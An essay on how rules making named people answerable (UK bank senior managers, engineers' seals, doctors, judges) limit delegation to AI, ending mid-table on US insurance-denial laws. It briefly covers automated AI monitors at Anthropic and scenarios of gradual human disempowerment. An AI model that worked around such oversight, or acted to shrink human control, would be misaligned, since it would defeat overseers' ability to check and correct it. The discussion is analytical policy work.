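# Personal accountability as a limit on delegating decisions to AI

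## What it means to make one person answer for a decision

Some laws require a specific, named person to answer for a decision without specifying how much of it a machine may make. Such rules cover senior managers in UK banks, doctors who sign for a treatment, engineers who put their seal on a drawing, and US officials who certify that a government payment is correct and legal. Liability is personal, so the individual may face a fine, repayment, loss of a licence, a ban from the industry, or prosecution. These rules predate today's AI systems, but now that AI does more of the preparatory work, their defenders hope they will also limit how much people delegate to it. Critics expect that people will instead approve work they cannot check and take the blame when it fails.

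### A court order in Mississippi

On July 20, 2025, Henry T. Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that paused a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. A law clerk had drafted it with Perplexity, a generative AI tool. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. After the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version and removed the original from the public docket. When the state attorney general asked for an explanation, Wingate replied that "No further explanation is warranted," according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely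 To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*.

Wingate (2025) explained the errors in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked for an explanation in writing. He attributed them to "a lapse in human oversight", saying that someone had docketed an early draft that had not gone through the chambers' usual rounds of review. He did not explain how a draft at that stage could go out in his name. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he had signed the ruling. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had also signed an AI-assisted opinion, which he withdrew on July 23 because it attributed quotes to earlier decisions that did not contain them.

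### Causing, explaining and paying for it

The question of who was responsible for the Mississippi order is ambiguous, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a ship's captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. The captain always maintained that winter storms were responsible for the loss of his ship. The courts found the captain responsible, criminally for his negligence and in civil law for the lives and property lost. Both uses of the word are correct, but the captain's means only that the storms caused the loss, since nobody can call a storm to account.

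Having to explain an outcome is also different from being punished for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on the philosophy of criminal law, calls the duty to explain "answerability" and exposure to blame and punishment "liability". In its example, you come home to find your parked car dented, and a man tells you that he drove into it. You would expect him to explain himself, and could fault him for walking off with a shrug, but you would not blame him for the damage yet. If he swerved to avoid a child, or the steering failed in a car he had looked after well, he did the damage but is not to blame for it. Swerving to avoid a snail would not be a good enough explanation. Answerability therefore creates a presumption of liability, which a good enough explanation defeats.

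In Mississippi, the causes were the tool that produced the errors, the clerk who used it and whoever docketed the draft. Wingate gave the explanation, but only after someone with the standing to demand one did so. According to a Law360 headline, the judges were unlikely to be disciplined, and the clerk was the only person whose conduct Wingate reported acting on.

A lawyer in another federal court fared differently. The Eleventh Circuit's *Judicial Complaint No. 11-26-90094* recounts how she filed a brief that cited non-existent cases. She told the judge that she had not prepared it and that her daughter might have used AI to do so. He found that she had violated Rule 11, under which lawyers vouch for what they file, by failing to review the brief. He ordered her to notify her existing clients of his findings and, for five years, to file a copy of his order in every case she had in that court.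 On her own account she had done little to cause the text, and she bore the whole penalty. (The comparison with the judges is not a clean one, since the same judge had found that she made misrepresentations in an earlier case.)

Lawmakers can also choose what must be proved before someone has to explain her conduct, and whether a good explanation clears her. In most criminal cases the prosecution must prove both the act and a guilty mind before the defendant has to answer. Under the UK's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer as soon as the prosecution proves the sale, but she avoids conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* treats this as strict answerability, as opposed to strict liability, under which she would be guilty however careful she had been. Rules about named persons differ in the same way,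 and with AI the difference affects what those persons have reason to do. If they are liable regardless of care, they have a reason to worry about the error itself, but if they can avoid liability by showing care, they have a reason to do whatever will later count as care, which may or may not catch errors.

### Signers and managers

A signer approves individual decisions or documents, while a manager answers for a whole area of business, including thousands of decisions that he or she never sees. Wingate was both, because he signed the order and ran the chambers in which a draft could go out unreviewed.

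When something goes wrong, the signer has to answer for whether they checked a particular decision, while the manager has to answer for whether the arrangement they set up was good enough. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give an example of the manager's position in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, which runs to dozens of items an hour. If she approved every message, she would be a signer, and the agent would save her very little time. Instead, she sets rules in advance about what it may send and when it must ask her, and she inspects what it did afterwards. If the agent then forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues ask whether her rules protected what her role obliged her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work as closely as the risks required. They do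 not ask whether she foresaw that particular message.

On their account, she must answer for the harm even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Whether anyone should blame her is a separate question. The example also suggests how AI is changing the role of the people these laws name. As machines prepare more decisions, signing each one with care becomes impractical, and the signer gradually takes on a manager's job while the law still treats every signature as a separate judgement.

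### How a rule can limit delegation without stating a limit

A rule that makes one person answer for a decision can limit the use of AI even if it never mentions AI, because it gives them a personal reason to resist delegating the decision.

The bluntest response to being held accountable for a decision is to refuse to use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that when Senator Grassley questioned Judge Neals, Neals blamed an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology from his chambers. No law required the ban. Refusal can go too far, and other judges and law professors told the outlet that courts had more to gain from embracing the technology.

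In response, Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff print all the cited cases and attach them to the final draft. AI may still help with the writing, but checking takes up some of the time it saves.

A signer can also ask for more in return for taking the risk. An engineer who answers for a machine's calculations may want a larger fee, or an employer who pays for insurance and legal defence, and either reduces the savings from having a machine prepare the design. Or the signer may insist on limiting what the system does, for example by letting it summarise the filings but not quote the law.

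Neither judge seems to have faced a penalty. Having to explain themselves to a senator, with the press watching, was apparently enough to make both tighten their practice. But a federal judge is in an unusually strong position because he runs his own chambers and no employer can pass the work to a colleague who signs faster. If a doctor in a large hospital or an engineer in a large firm refuses to sign, someone else may sign instead.

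People who must approve an AI's decisions come under more pressure as the AI gets faster, because their step then accounts for more of the delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the AI developer Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. An employer who sees a figure like that will want faster approvals.

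Signers can also sign without checking and hope that errors are rare or go unnoticed. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how much effort checking takes, how likely a mistake is to be discovered, and how heavy the penalty would be.

### Automation bias and the five roles

Even a signer who means to check may do it badly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following the machine when it is wrong, as when a clerk copies a quotation that the tool made up. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. Wingate's chambers use a citation checker that itself contains AI, and a reader who took the absence of a warning as proof that a citation was sound would miss whatever the checker missed. This is presumably why, as Wingate notes, his clerks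 verify its work.

By his account, the July order was a cruder failure than either, since the final review never took place. Automation bias is the harder problem because it can make a review ineffective even when it does take place. Baum and colleagues describe how monitoring gets worse over time as attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Personal liability gives a signer a motive to resist this, but not the skill or time to do so.

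How much a person can check depends on their role in the process. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sets out a commonly used scale that sorts AI agents by the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The examples below come from *The Mills Review* (2026), in which Mills applied Feng and colleagues' scale to UK retail finance.

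| Level | Role of the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: does the work and calls on AI as a tool | AI summarises the terms of a product |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the AI | Person and AI compare savings products, refining the search as they go |
| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the AI leads | AI builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
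| 4 | Approver: signs off key steps while the AI acts | AI prepares a transfer for approval |
| 5 | Observer: monitors while the AI acts | AI carries out actions and logs them for later review |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice and need not follow from its capability. Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, would behave at each level. The user's move from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) matters most for anyone who signs off on the result. At level 3, the agent might ask the user what the report should look like. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks for a yes or no. The approver sees a finished proposal and little of what the agent considered and rejected.

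Feng and colleagues recommend level 4, in which the person acts as an approver, for work with many lower-stakes decisions, though they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its open problems. For high-stakes expert work, where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences, they favour level 1. Professionals who must sign off on decisions often do high-stakes work, yet when they sign at the end of a file prepared by AI, they are acting as approvers, as in level 4.

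### Formal authority and actual say

The question also matters outside courts and banks, to people who fear that humans will lose influence over their own institutions without any machine rebelling. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and officials who can question or refuse an order. If AI replaces people in these roles, that need disappears. Each replacement may look sensible at the time, and a company that insists on close human oversight risks losing out to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humans could lose influence even if every AI system does what its designers intend. They imagine politicians who still pass the laws but turn to AI to learn what to legislate, how to word it and even what the law currently is.

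*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people lose both their practical influence and any realistic means of regaining it, though they may keep their formal authority. Delegation alone does not meet this definition. Critiques of the wider scenario include *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), but the narrower worry that people will hold authority without any actual say does not depend on the fate of civilisation.

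Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people at AI companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Other AI systems already do much of the monitoring and testing on which those decisions rest. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

A law that requires a named person's approval keeps one human being in a position to refuse. Whether that person is able and willing to use the position is the point on which opinion divides, and there are four main views:

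1. Personal liability keeps people in control, because someone who stands to lose a licence or a career will not approve what he or she cannot vouch for.
2. Personal liability produces scapegoats, who take the blame for systems over which they had little control.
3. Liability belongs with the firm that uses the system or the company that makes it, since they profit from it and are able to change it.
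4. A person should have to answer for a decision only if he or she had real power to control it.

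## Why UK finance makes senior managers personally answerable

UK finance has the most developed legal form of the belief that personal liability keeps people in control of what they delegate. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), each main area of a bank's business has a named executive who answers to the regulators for it, whoever or whatever does the work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Both enforce the regime and apply it to AI as they would to anything else a firm uses.

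### The complaint after 2008

The state's cash outlay on rescuing British banks in the financial crisis peaked at £133 billion, or more than £2,000 for every person in the country, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013). Parliament set up the Commission of ten MPs and peers in 2012, after it emerged that bankers had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. One of its main complaints was that almost nobody at the top had faced consequences. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, told the House of Lords that regulators had fined only one senior banker over the crisis and had taken no action against any chief executive (Parallel Parliament, *Banking*, 2013).

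Regulators already vetted senior bankers under the Approved Persons Regime, but approval did not specify what each person was responsible for. When a bank failed, its executives could say that they had not known, or that a committee had decided, and the regulator had little to contradict them with. The Commission called this an "accountability firewall" of collective responsibility.

The Commission proposed that banks assign every key responsibility in advance to a specific senior person, who would remain responsible even if they delegated the work or a committee made the decision. The Commission had subordinates and boards in mind, but the principle applies equally to software. An executive who says nobody could have known what the model was doing is making the excuse that bankers made after 2008, and the reply is the same, that the executive was responsible for that area.

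The regime began in March 2016 with banks and the largest investment firms. By 2019 the regulators had extended it in stages across the sector (FCA, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review*, 2026).

### Why regulators want a person as well as a firm

The Transparency Task Force's *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) argues that fining firms deters very little, because they often absorb fines as a cost of doing business and the money comes from shareholders who did nothing wrong. Mills applies similar reasoning to AI. If firms race to adopt the technology, a firm bent on growth may come to treat regulatory sanctions as a "priced risk" and carry on. It is harder for executives to treat the loss of their own careers this way.

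Senior managers also have the most power over how much a machine decides. They rarely see individual decisions, but they choose whether to buy a system, what it may do without approval, how many people check it and when to switch it off. An employee who signs at the end of the process usually has none of these choices. Making managers liable motivates people who can redesign the process, and it covers delegation that happens well before anyone signs. I think most critics would concede that this is the best part of the regulators' case, though liability works only if managers believe that the regulators will enforce it.

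### How the regime works

The regulators keep a numbered list of senior management functions. The chief executive is SMF1, the chief risk officer is SMF4, and SMF18 is whoever has overall responsibility for an area that no other function covers. Before someone takes up one of these posts, the firm must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper and then apply to the regulators for approval.

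Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. The FCA (2013) wanted managers to accept this statement formally, so that every key risk in a bank would have an owner whom regulators could pursue after a failure. The firm must give each compulsory responsibility to a senior manager, normally the most senior person who runs that area. Banks and other larger firms also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how the individual statements fit together and who reports to whom. A gap on the map, such as an AI supplier that no executive oversees, should be visible before anything goes wrong.

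The duty of responsibility gives these documents their force. When the firm breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for the area where the breach happened, if that manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulators have to prove that there was a breach, that it happened in the manager's area, and that the manager's steps fell short.

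The Commission had instead proposed that, once regulators had won a case against a firm, its senior managers should have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps, much as a shopkeeper must under the Food Safety Act. The FCA welcomed the idea because it thought this would protect managers who had done their job and make the others easier to pursue. Parliament legislated for it but in 2016 replaced it with the present duty.

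The choice of who bears the burden of proof matters more with AI than it did with human subordinates. If nobody can reconstruct why a model behaved as it did, the uncertainty counts against the side with that burden, which is now the regulator. If the regulator can point to a test nobody ran or a warning nobody read, the uncertainty protects the manager less.

Regulators can also punish individuals for breaking conduct rules. Most staff must act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective control. If they delegate a responsibility, they must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and to oversee how that person carries it out. This last rule is awkward to apply to AI because a machine is not legally a person. As Mills notes, nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so managers remain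 answerable for whatever they delegate to one.

The certification tier sits below the senior managers. It covers staff whose jobs could do significant harm to the firm or its customers, such as advisers who deal with clients and traders who take large risks. The firm, rather than the regulators, must assess each of them as fit and proper, issue a certificate and repeat both steps every year.

### One lending tool, several managers

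A bank might buy an AI tool to assess mortgage applications from people with irregular incomes. The tool would recommend a decision, and underwriters would guide it on unusual cases. Mills places this kind of specialist lending at level 3 of the autonomy scale, where the person acts as a consultant. If the supplier then updated its model and the tool started to overestimate what seasonal workers can repay, the bank could make several hundred unaffordable loans before anyone noticed.

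The supplier has no senior managers under the regime, but the bank does. Firms divide the work differently, so the table shows one plausible arrangement.

| Person | What he or she would have to explain |
|---|---|
| Head of mortgage lending | Why the tool suited these borrowers, and who was watching how the loans turned out |
| Chief risk officer (SMF4) | How the bank tested the model, and whether it tested again after the update |
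| Chief operations officer (SMF24) | Whether the contract obliged the supplier to give notice of updates, and whether the bank could go back to the old version |
| Chief executive (SMF1) | Whether the other three had clear responsibilities and enough staff |
| Underwriters | Whether they used due skill and care in the cases they handled |

The duty of responsibility applies to the four executives. The underwriters are subject only to the conduct rules, and to the certification tier if their jobs fall within it.

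A guide by GLACIS (2026), a vendor and so not a neutral source, suggests a similar split. It also cites a 2024 FCA survey in which 84% of firms had an individual accountable for their approach to AI, though most firms reported three or more accountable people or bodies. This is uncomfortably close to the arrangement the Commission complained about. The risk officer can say that operations never mentioned the update, and the head of lending can say that testing was the risk officer's job. The regime's remedy is the statements of responsibilities, which can quickly settle the dispute if they specified beforehand who had to watch for supplier updates. If they did not mention AI at all, regulators must again work out who should have known.

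The same four executives would be answerable if the bank moved the tool to level 4, where underwriters approve finished decisions, or to level 5, where the tool lends by itself within set limits, but they would have less human judgement to cite in their defence.

### Why there is no senior manager for AI

Neither regulator has created a function that makes one executive answerable for all of a firm's AI, and Mills does not recommend one, as lawyers at Skadden point out (Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*).

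UK financial regulators say they hold senior managers personally answerable because rules about outcomes stay useful longer than rules about technology. The FCA says it can keep pace with AI because it relies on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025, when he started work, and the following summer. None of them required a change to the rule that lenders must not make unaffordable loans.

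The Commission's diagnosis is another reason. A head of lending who could blame a head of AI would have a new excuse. If Mills is right that leading firms will have AI in almost every function by 2030, a head of AI at one of those firms would be accountable for nearly everything it did but manage very little of it.

One objection is that the head of lending may understand mortgages but know next to nothing about machine learning, in which case a specialist might be the only senior person able to ask the supplier the right questions. Under the present rules, the bank can still hire that specialist and the head of lending can take the advice, but the head of lending remains responsible.

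Banks have assessed ordinary loan applications automatically for years, and their managers answer for decisions that no human looked at. Mills points out that adding AI to a process that was already automatic leaves the human role much as it was. Cases where AI replaces a person's judgement are harder.

Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough as AI improves, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

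### What the Mills Review found

The fullest official examination of how well the regime works for AI is the review that the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. It called for evidence between January 26 and February 24, 2026, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), and published the results on July 6. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries. He also held meetings and roundtables with firms, technology companies, academics, consumer groups and foreign regulators. The review covers only retail finance, and the board decides which of its recommendations to adopt.

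This is good evidence of what the industry thinks and how the regulator reasons. It is not a test of whether named managers control AI better than unnamed ones would, because Mills did not compare the two. He was also judging a framework that he had helped to build. (He says so himself, with some pride, about the Consumer Duty.)

His main finding on accountability is that the regime works while AI advises and people decide. He goes through the autonomy scale level by level:

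- At levels 1 and 2, where the person is an operator or collaborator, accountability is clear.
- At level 3, where the person is a consultant, it is still clear, but staff may need to challenge the AI's output effectively.
- At level 4, where the person is an approver, it remains clear who is accountable, but overseeing the process becomes harder.
- At level 5, where the person is an observer, the firm is likely to struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control, and accountability becomes harder to exercise.

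Mills uses "meaningful human control" to mean that people understand the system well enough, and have enough authority over it, to challenge and override what it does. AI's opacity makes this difficult at the upper levels, and so does drift, in which a model that passed its tests becomes less reliable as customers, products or fraud patterns change. Together they could leave the regulator unable to trace an AI-run process's actions to a particular manager.

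Other parts of financial regulation come under strain sooner than the senior managers regime. Mills sees complications for the operational resilience rules at level 1, because so many firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. But level 4 is not far off. Mills reports that some programmers in financial firms already act as approvers of AI-written code, and he expects many firms to move significantly further up the scale by 2030.

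He also says that keeping a human "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms must be able to say what that person is supposed to do, what information they receive, when they can step in, and how the firm records a challenge. Kirk and colleagues tell their clients much the same, and advise them to update statements of responsibilities as AI takes on more.

Mills's most contentious claim in the review is that firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes even where aspects of a model's behaviour, performance and change "sit outside their direct control." The imaginary bank's executives would therefore answer for a model update that the supplier made without asking them.

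"Accountable" here is closer to "answerable" than to "liable". Executives have to explain themselves, but they are liable under the duty of responsibility only if their own steps fell short. Those who chose to depend on a supplier that could change the model could have insisted on notice, tested the new version or kept the old one running. The case for holding them accountable weakens as these options run out. Many firms told Mills that they could see little of the models their suppliers provide and had little control over them, and a bank that needs a leading model has only a few companies to buy from. The manager's remaining choice is then whether to use the tool at all, and a defender of the regime would say that accountability should influence that choice.

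Mills hopes the problem will ease, because future models may be less opaque and better testing before and after deployment may help managers show what they did. Meanwhile, he recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show they took reasonable steps. The FCA was also preparing a more general guide to good and poor practice in using AI, which Slaughter and May expected later in 2026.

His advice to the FCA about its own use of AI is more cautious than his advice to firms. He says the regulator should let AI prepare supervisory actions for a human to approve, but should not go as far as level 5. He sets no such limit for banks, and says only that some of the rules will need adapting if systems become fully autonomous.

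### Nobody asked for a different model

The call for evidence asked whether the regime was still fit for purpose, according to Ropes & Gray's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* (2026). No firm argued that its accountability model should change. Firms consistently said that accountability should stay with senior managers, who would exercise it through systems, controls and oversight. They regarded the rules as flexible enough for new ways of doing business, but wanted clarity about how to apply them.

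This endorsement is weaker than it looks, even though the people who would bear the liability work for the firms that gave it. The firms had already spent a decade and a good deal of money complying with the regime, and rules written specially for AI might have been worse for them. Firms and their executives also have different interests. A firm can easily accept a rule that gives the regulator an individual to pursue, and Mills does not report what senior managers would have said privately. Most firms' AI was also still at the lower levels of the scale, where nobody expects the regime to fail.

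The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that personal liability seriously restrains delegation. If executives were turning down profitable AI systems because they feared for their careers, at least one firm in a consultation of this size would probably have complained. Firms may agree because the regime requires care they would take anyway, or because they expect to satisfy it with paperwork.

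However, firms told Mills that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make them more confident about adopting delegated and autonomous AI, so uncertainty about personal liability is probably holding some of them back. Mills wants the guidance partly to encourage wide adoption, which he thinks could support growth. If it works as he hopes, managers will know better what they must do and will delegate more. Whether that is a loss of human control depends on whether the steps listed in the guidance involve real control, and Mills leaves their content to the FCA.

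### Halving the burden

While Mills was working, the government and both regulators were cutting back the regime. All three aim to halve its burden on firms while keeping individual accountability robust, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published on April 22.

The regulators made the first changes under their existing powers. Most took effect on April 24 and the rest on July 10. A firm that loses a senior manager unexpectedly now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, rather than 12 weeks to obtain it. It can also send the regulators changes to statements of responsibilities in batches, up to six months later than the old rules allowed. The FCA removed overlapping certifications, which affected about 15% of certified roles, and raised by 30% some of the size thresholds above which stricter requirements apply. The median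 approval time also fell from 62 days to 28 in a year, according to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

The larger changes need an Act of Parliament, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) reports that the King's Speech of May 13 included a bill to ease the regime. The government wants to take the certification tier out of statute and let the regulators design something lighter. For some senior posts, a firm would make its own assessment and then only have to notify the regulators of the appointment. The government would also remove the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and the statutory duties to train staff in the conduct rules and report breaches, though the regulators could set their own requirements in their rulebooks.

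These reforms would not change the duty of responsibility. An executive whose appointment the firm had only reported to the regulators would be as exposed to liability as one the regulators had approved. On this view, the reforms only remove paperwork, and there is evidence that some of it did little. Firms with many certified staff told the Treasury that they carried out thousands of assessments a year, and several said that the certificate had become a formality.

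A minority of the 58 respondents disagreed. Some argued that certification supports a culture of accountability below the top level, and others that cutting too many senior functions could leave gaps or overload the remaining executives. When the proposals first appeared, the Transparency Task Force warned that one more scandal under a weaker regime could cancel the gains.

AI makes these objections stronger than they were in 2016. The regime depends on an accurate record of who was responsible for what, and AI suppliers can change a model many times in six months. Firms must still keep their own records complete, so the evidence should exist, but the regulators may see it late. AI also affects the certification tier. When a bank replaces certified advisers with an AI system, it no longer has anyone at that level whose fitness it must assess, and more of the responsibility falls on the few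 executives above.

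## Why doctors and engineers must sign

Unlike a bank's senior managers, engineers and doctors usually answer for the individual drawings or prescriptions they sign. They need a licence to practise, and a state board can revoke it. Their professions argue that signers with that much to lose will check the work before signing, and that they cannot pass the duty to anyone else, whether a subordinate, a supplier or, now, a program.

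The signer owes this duty to the public before the employer. If someone overrules a North Carolina engineer's judgement in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client and the regulators of the possible consequences, according to training slides from the state's transport department (NCDOT, 2026). This should make it somewhat harder for an employer to get around a refusal by finding someone else to sign, because the next engineer is also licensed and has the same duty.

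### The seal and responsible charge

An engineer's seal is an ink or digital stamp that identifies a licensed engineer. The best-known ruling on what the seal commits an engineer to is the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Under the Missouri statute in that case, the seal was legally equivalent to a signature, and the engineer was personally responsible for the contents of every document that carried it. Sealing any one plan made the engineer responsible for the whole project, unless he attached a signed statement listing the documents he took responsibility for and disclaiming the rest. It was a misdemeanour for an engineer to seal plans he had neither prepared nor personally supervised.

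The engineering profession calls the supervision it expects "responsible charge". The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards for engineers and surveyors, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that the engineer must be active in the process from conception to completion. That engineer, or others under the engineer's direction and control, must make the engineering decisions. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in the design, does not count as responsible charge.

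Read strictly, NSPE's position rules out level 4 of the autonomy scale for engineering design. An approver who receives a finished set of AI-produced drawings is doing the after-the-fact review that NSPE considers inadequate, however careful that review is. An operator or collaborator, who sets the loads and assumptions and checks results along the way, could show responsible charge much more easily. Level 3, the consultant's role, is debatable, because NSPE lets "others" make decisions under the engineer's control and it is unclear whether "others" can include a program.

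The strict reading has a practical basis, because someone who took part in the design knows which assumptions everything else depends on, while a late reviewer has to guess where to look.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City fell into a lobby that held at least 1,500 people. The collapse killed 114 of them and injured at least 186. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm G.C.E., had put his seal on the structural drawings. His employee Daniel Duncan ran the project.

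In the original design, one walkway hung directly above the other. Six steel rods ran from the roof down through both and supported each directly, so the upper walkway did not carry the lower one. Havens, the company that made the steelwork, found this hard to build and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one with a second set of rods. The change doubled the load on the connections between the rods and the upper walkway. When a technician at G.C.E. queried it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." The court inferred that he had not done the calculations needed to check this. The connections in the original design could bear 60% of the load that the building code required, and those in the finished building could bear 31%.

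Nobody had properly designed those connections. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to do it, but his drawings looked complete, so Havens treated them as finished. Havens then sent back its own detailed drawings, and Duncan and Gillum approved them without checking the connections, although their firm's procedures called for a detailed check. After the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the whole atrium. The engineers checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

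After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found both men grossly negligent, and the licensing board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the discipline in 1988, though it struck out one finding against Gillum because the board had never charged him with it.

### The defences the court rejected

The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers customarily left such connections to the steel fabricator. The court replied that "Custom, practice, or 'bottom line' necessity cannot alter that responsibility." Missouri did not require a fabricator's employees to hold engineering licences, so if an engineer could hand responsibility to them, the board would have no power to discipline the people responsible. The court thought it inconceivable that legislators had intended this. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a design program has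 no licence that the board could revoke.

Gillum also testified that he could not accept responsibility for what other people did if he was "without authority and ability to direct them." This is close to the fourth main view on personal liability, that people should answer only for what they had real power to control. The court answered that he had accepted that responsibility when he took the contract and used his seal without a disclaimer. He could not give orders to Havens's staff, but he could have checked their drawings or refused to approve them.

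The commission defined gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so an engineer who checked carefully and still missed something would probably have kept his licence. The court was stricter with Gillum, holding him liable for Duncan's gross negligence as well as his own. It also said that both men could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because their offence was neglecting their duty. Under such a rule, an engineer who seals unchecked AI output breaches that duty by sealing it, even if the output turns out to be sound.

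The case is poor evidence that liability makes professionals careful. Gillum sealed the drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed them, even though the statute was in force and he could lose his licence. One failure cannot show how often the same rule led other engineers to check, but it does show that a clear duty and a severe penalty are not always enough.

### What engineering bodies say about AI

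Professional bodies have mostly applied the existing rule to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) adopted a policy that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer, who must keep responsibility for planning, design and public safety. HPAC's *ACEC Research* (2026), which reports on a study from an engineering trade association, gives firms the same message that engineers are responsible for the quality of the work whatever AI they use.

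NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) describes an ethics board case in which an engineer used AI tools to draft design documents and gave the documents only a cursory review before delivering them. The board found that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the work, but it did not object to the tools.

The engineering profession has not settled how involved a licensed engineer must be when AI does most of the designing. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), the notice for an October event, describes a working group that is still asking engineering firms, insurers and lawyers how generative and agentic AI affect a licensed engineer's obligations.

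NSPE would also like to extend licensing to the people who make AI. NSPE wants those who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. In an earlier submission to the US standards agency NIST, which NSPE's *AI Advances* describes, it asked for a licensed or certified individual with the authority to approve or reject an AI project. This would deal with Gillum's complaint, because the person who answered for the system would also have power over it. (NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain work and status from such a rule.)

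A more basic problem for state boards is that people forge seals or sell their use online. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) records that one of its committees heard a proposal to replace the stamp with digital authentication like that used by banks. This would help prove who sealed a drawing, but not whether that person had supervised the work. Another committee proposed that engineers with reason to believe someone has broken the profession's rules be required to tell the board if the matter involves a material error that could affect public safety.

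### The doctor's standard of care

Doctors have no seal, and the law lets them rely more on others. A doctor must use the skill and care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would use in similar circumstances. If a doctor harms a patient by falling short of this standard, the patient can sue for damages. A doctor usually does not lose a licence over a single lapse. In Missouri, the board can discipline a doctor for negligence only if it is gross or repeated. The state's highest court explained this rule in *Tendai v. Missouri State Board of Registration*, a 2005 case about an obstetrician whose patient had a stillbirth.

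In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards published guidance that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and expects them to be able to give a medical reason for following or departing from an AI recommendation. A doctor who follows a recommendation and can give no reason beyond the software's suggestion may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

The Missouri court refused to let common practice excuse the Hyatt engineers, but in medicine the standard of care depends largely on what competent doctors commonly do. If most doctors come to approve an AI's routine recommendations after a quick look, that could become acceptable practice. The standard could also come to require AI, so that a doctor who ignored a reliable tool would have to explain why. A standard based on common practice therefore limits delegation less than a duty set by statute.

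### Three laws on insurance denials

US health insurers increasingly use software to review whether treatments are medically necessary. Rather than rely on professional habit, California, Texas and Arizona have each passed a law meant to ensure that a person makes any decision to refuse payment, though the laws' requirements differ.

| Law | In force | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, decides on medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances |
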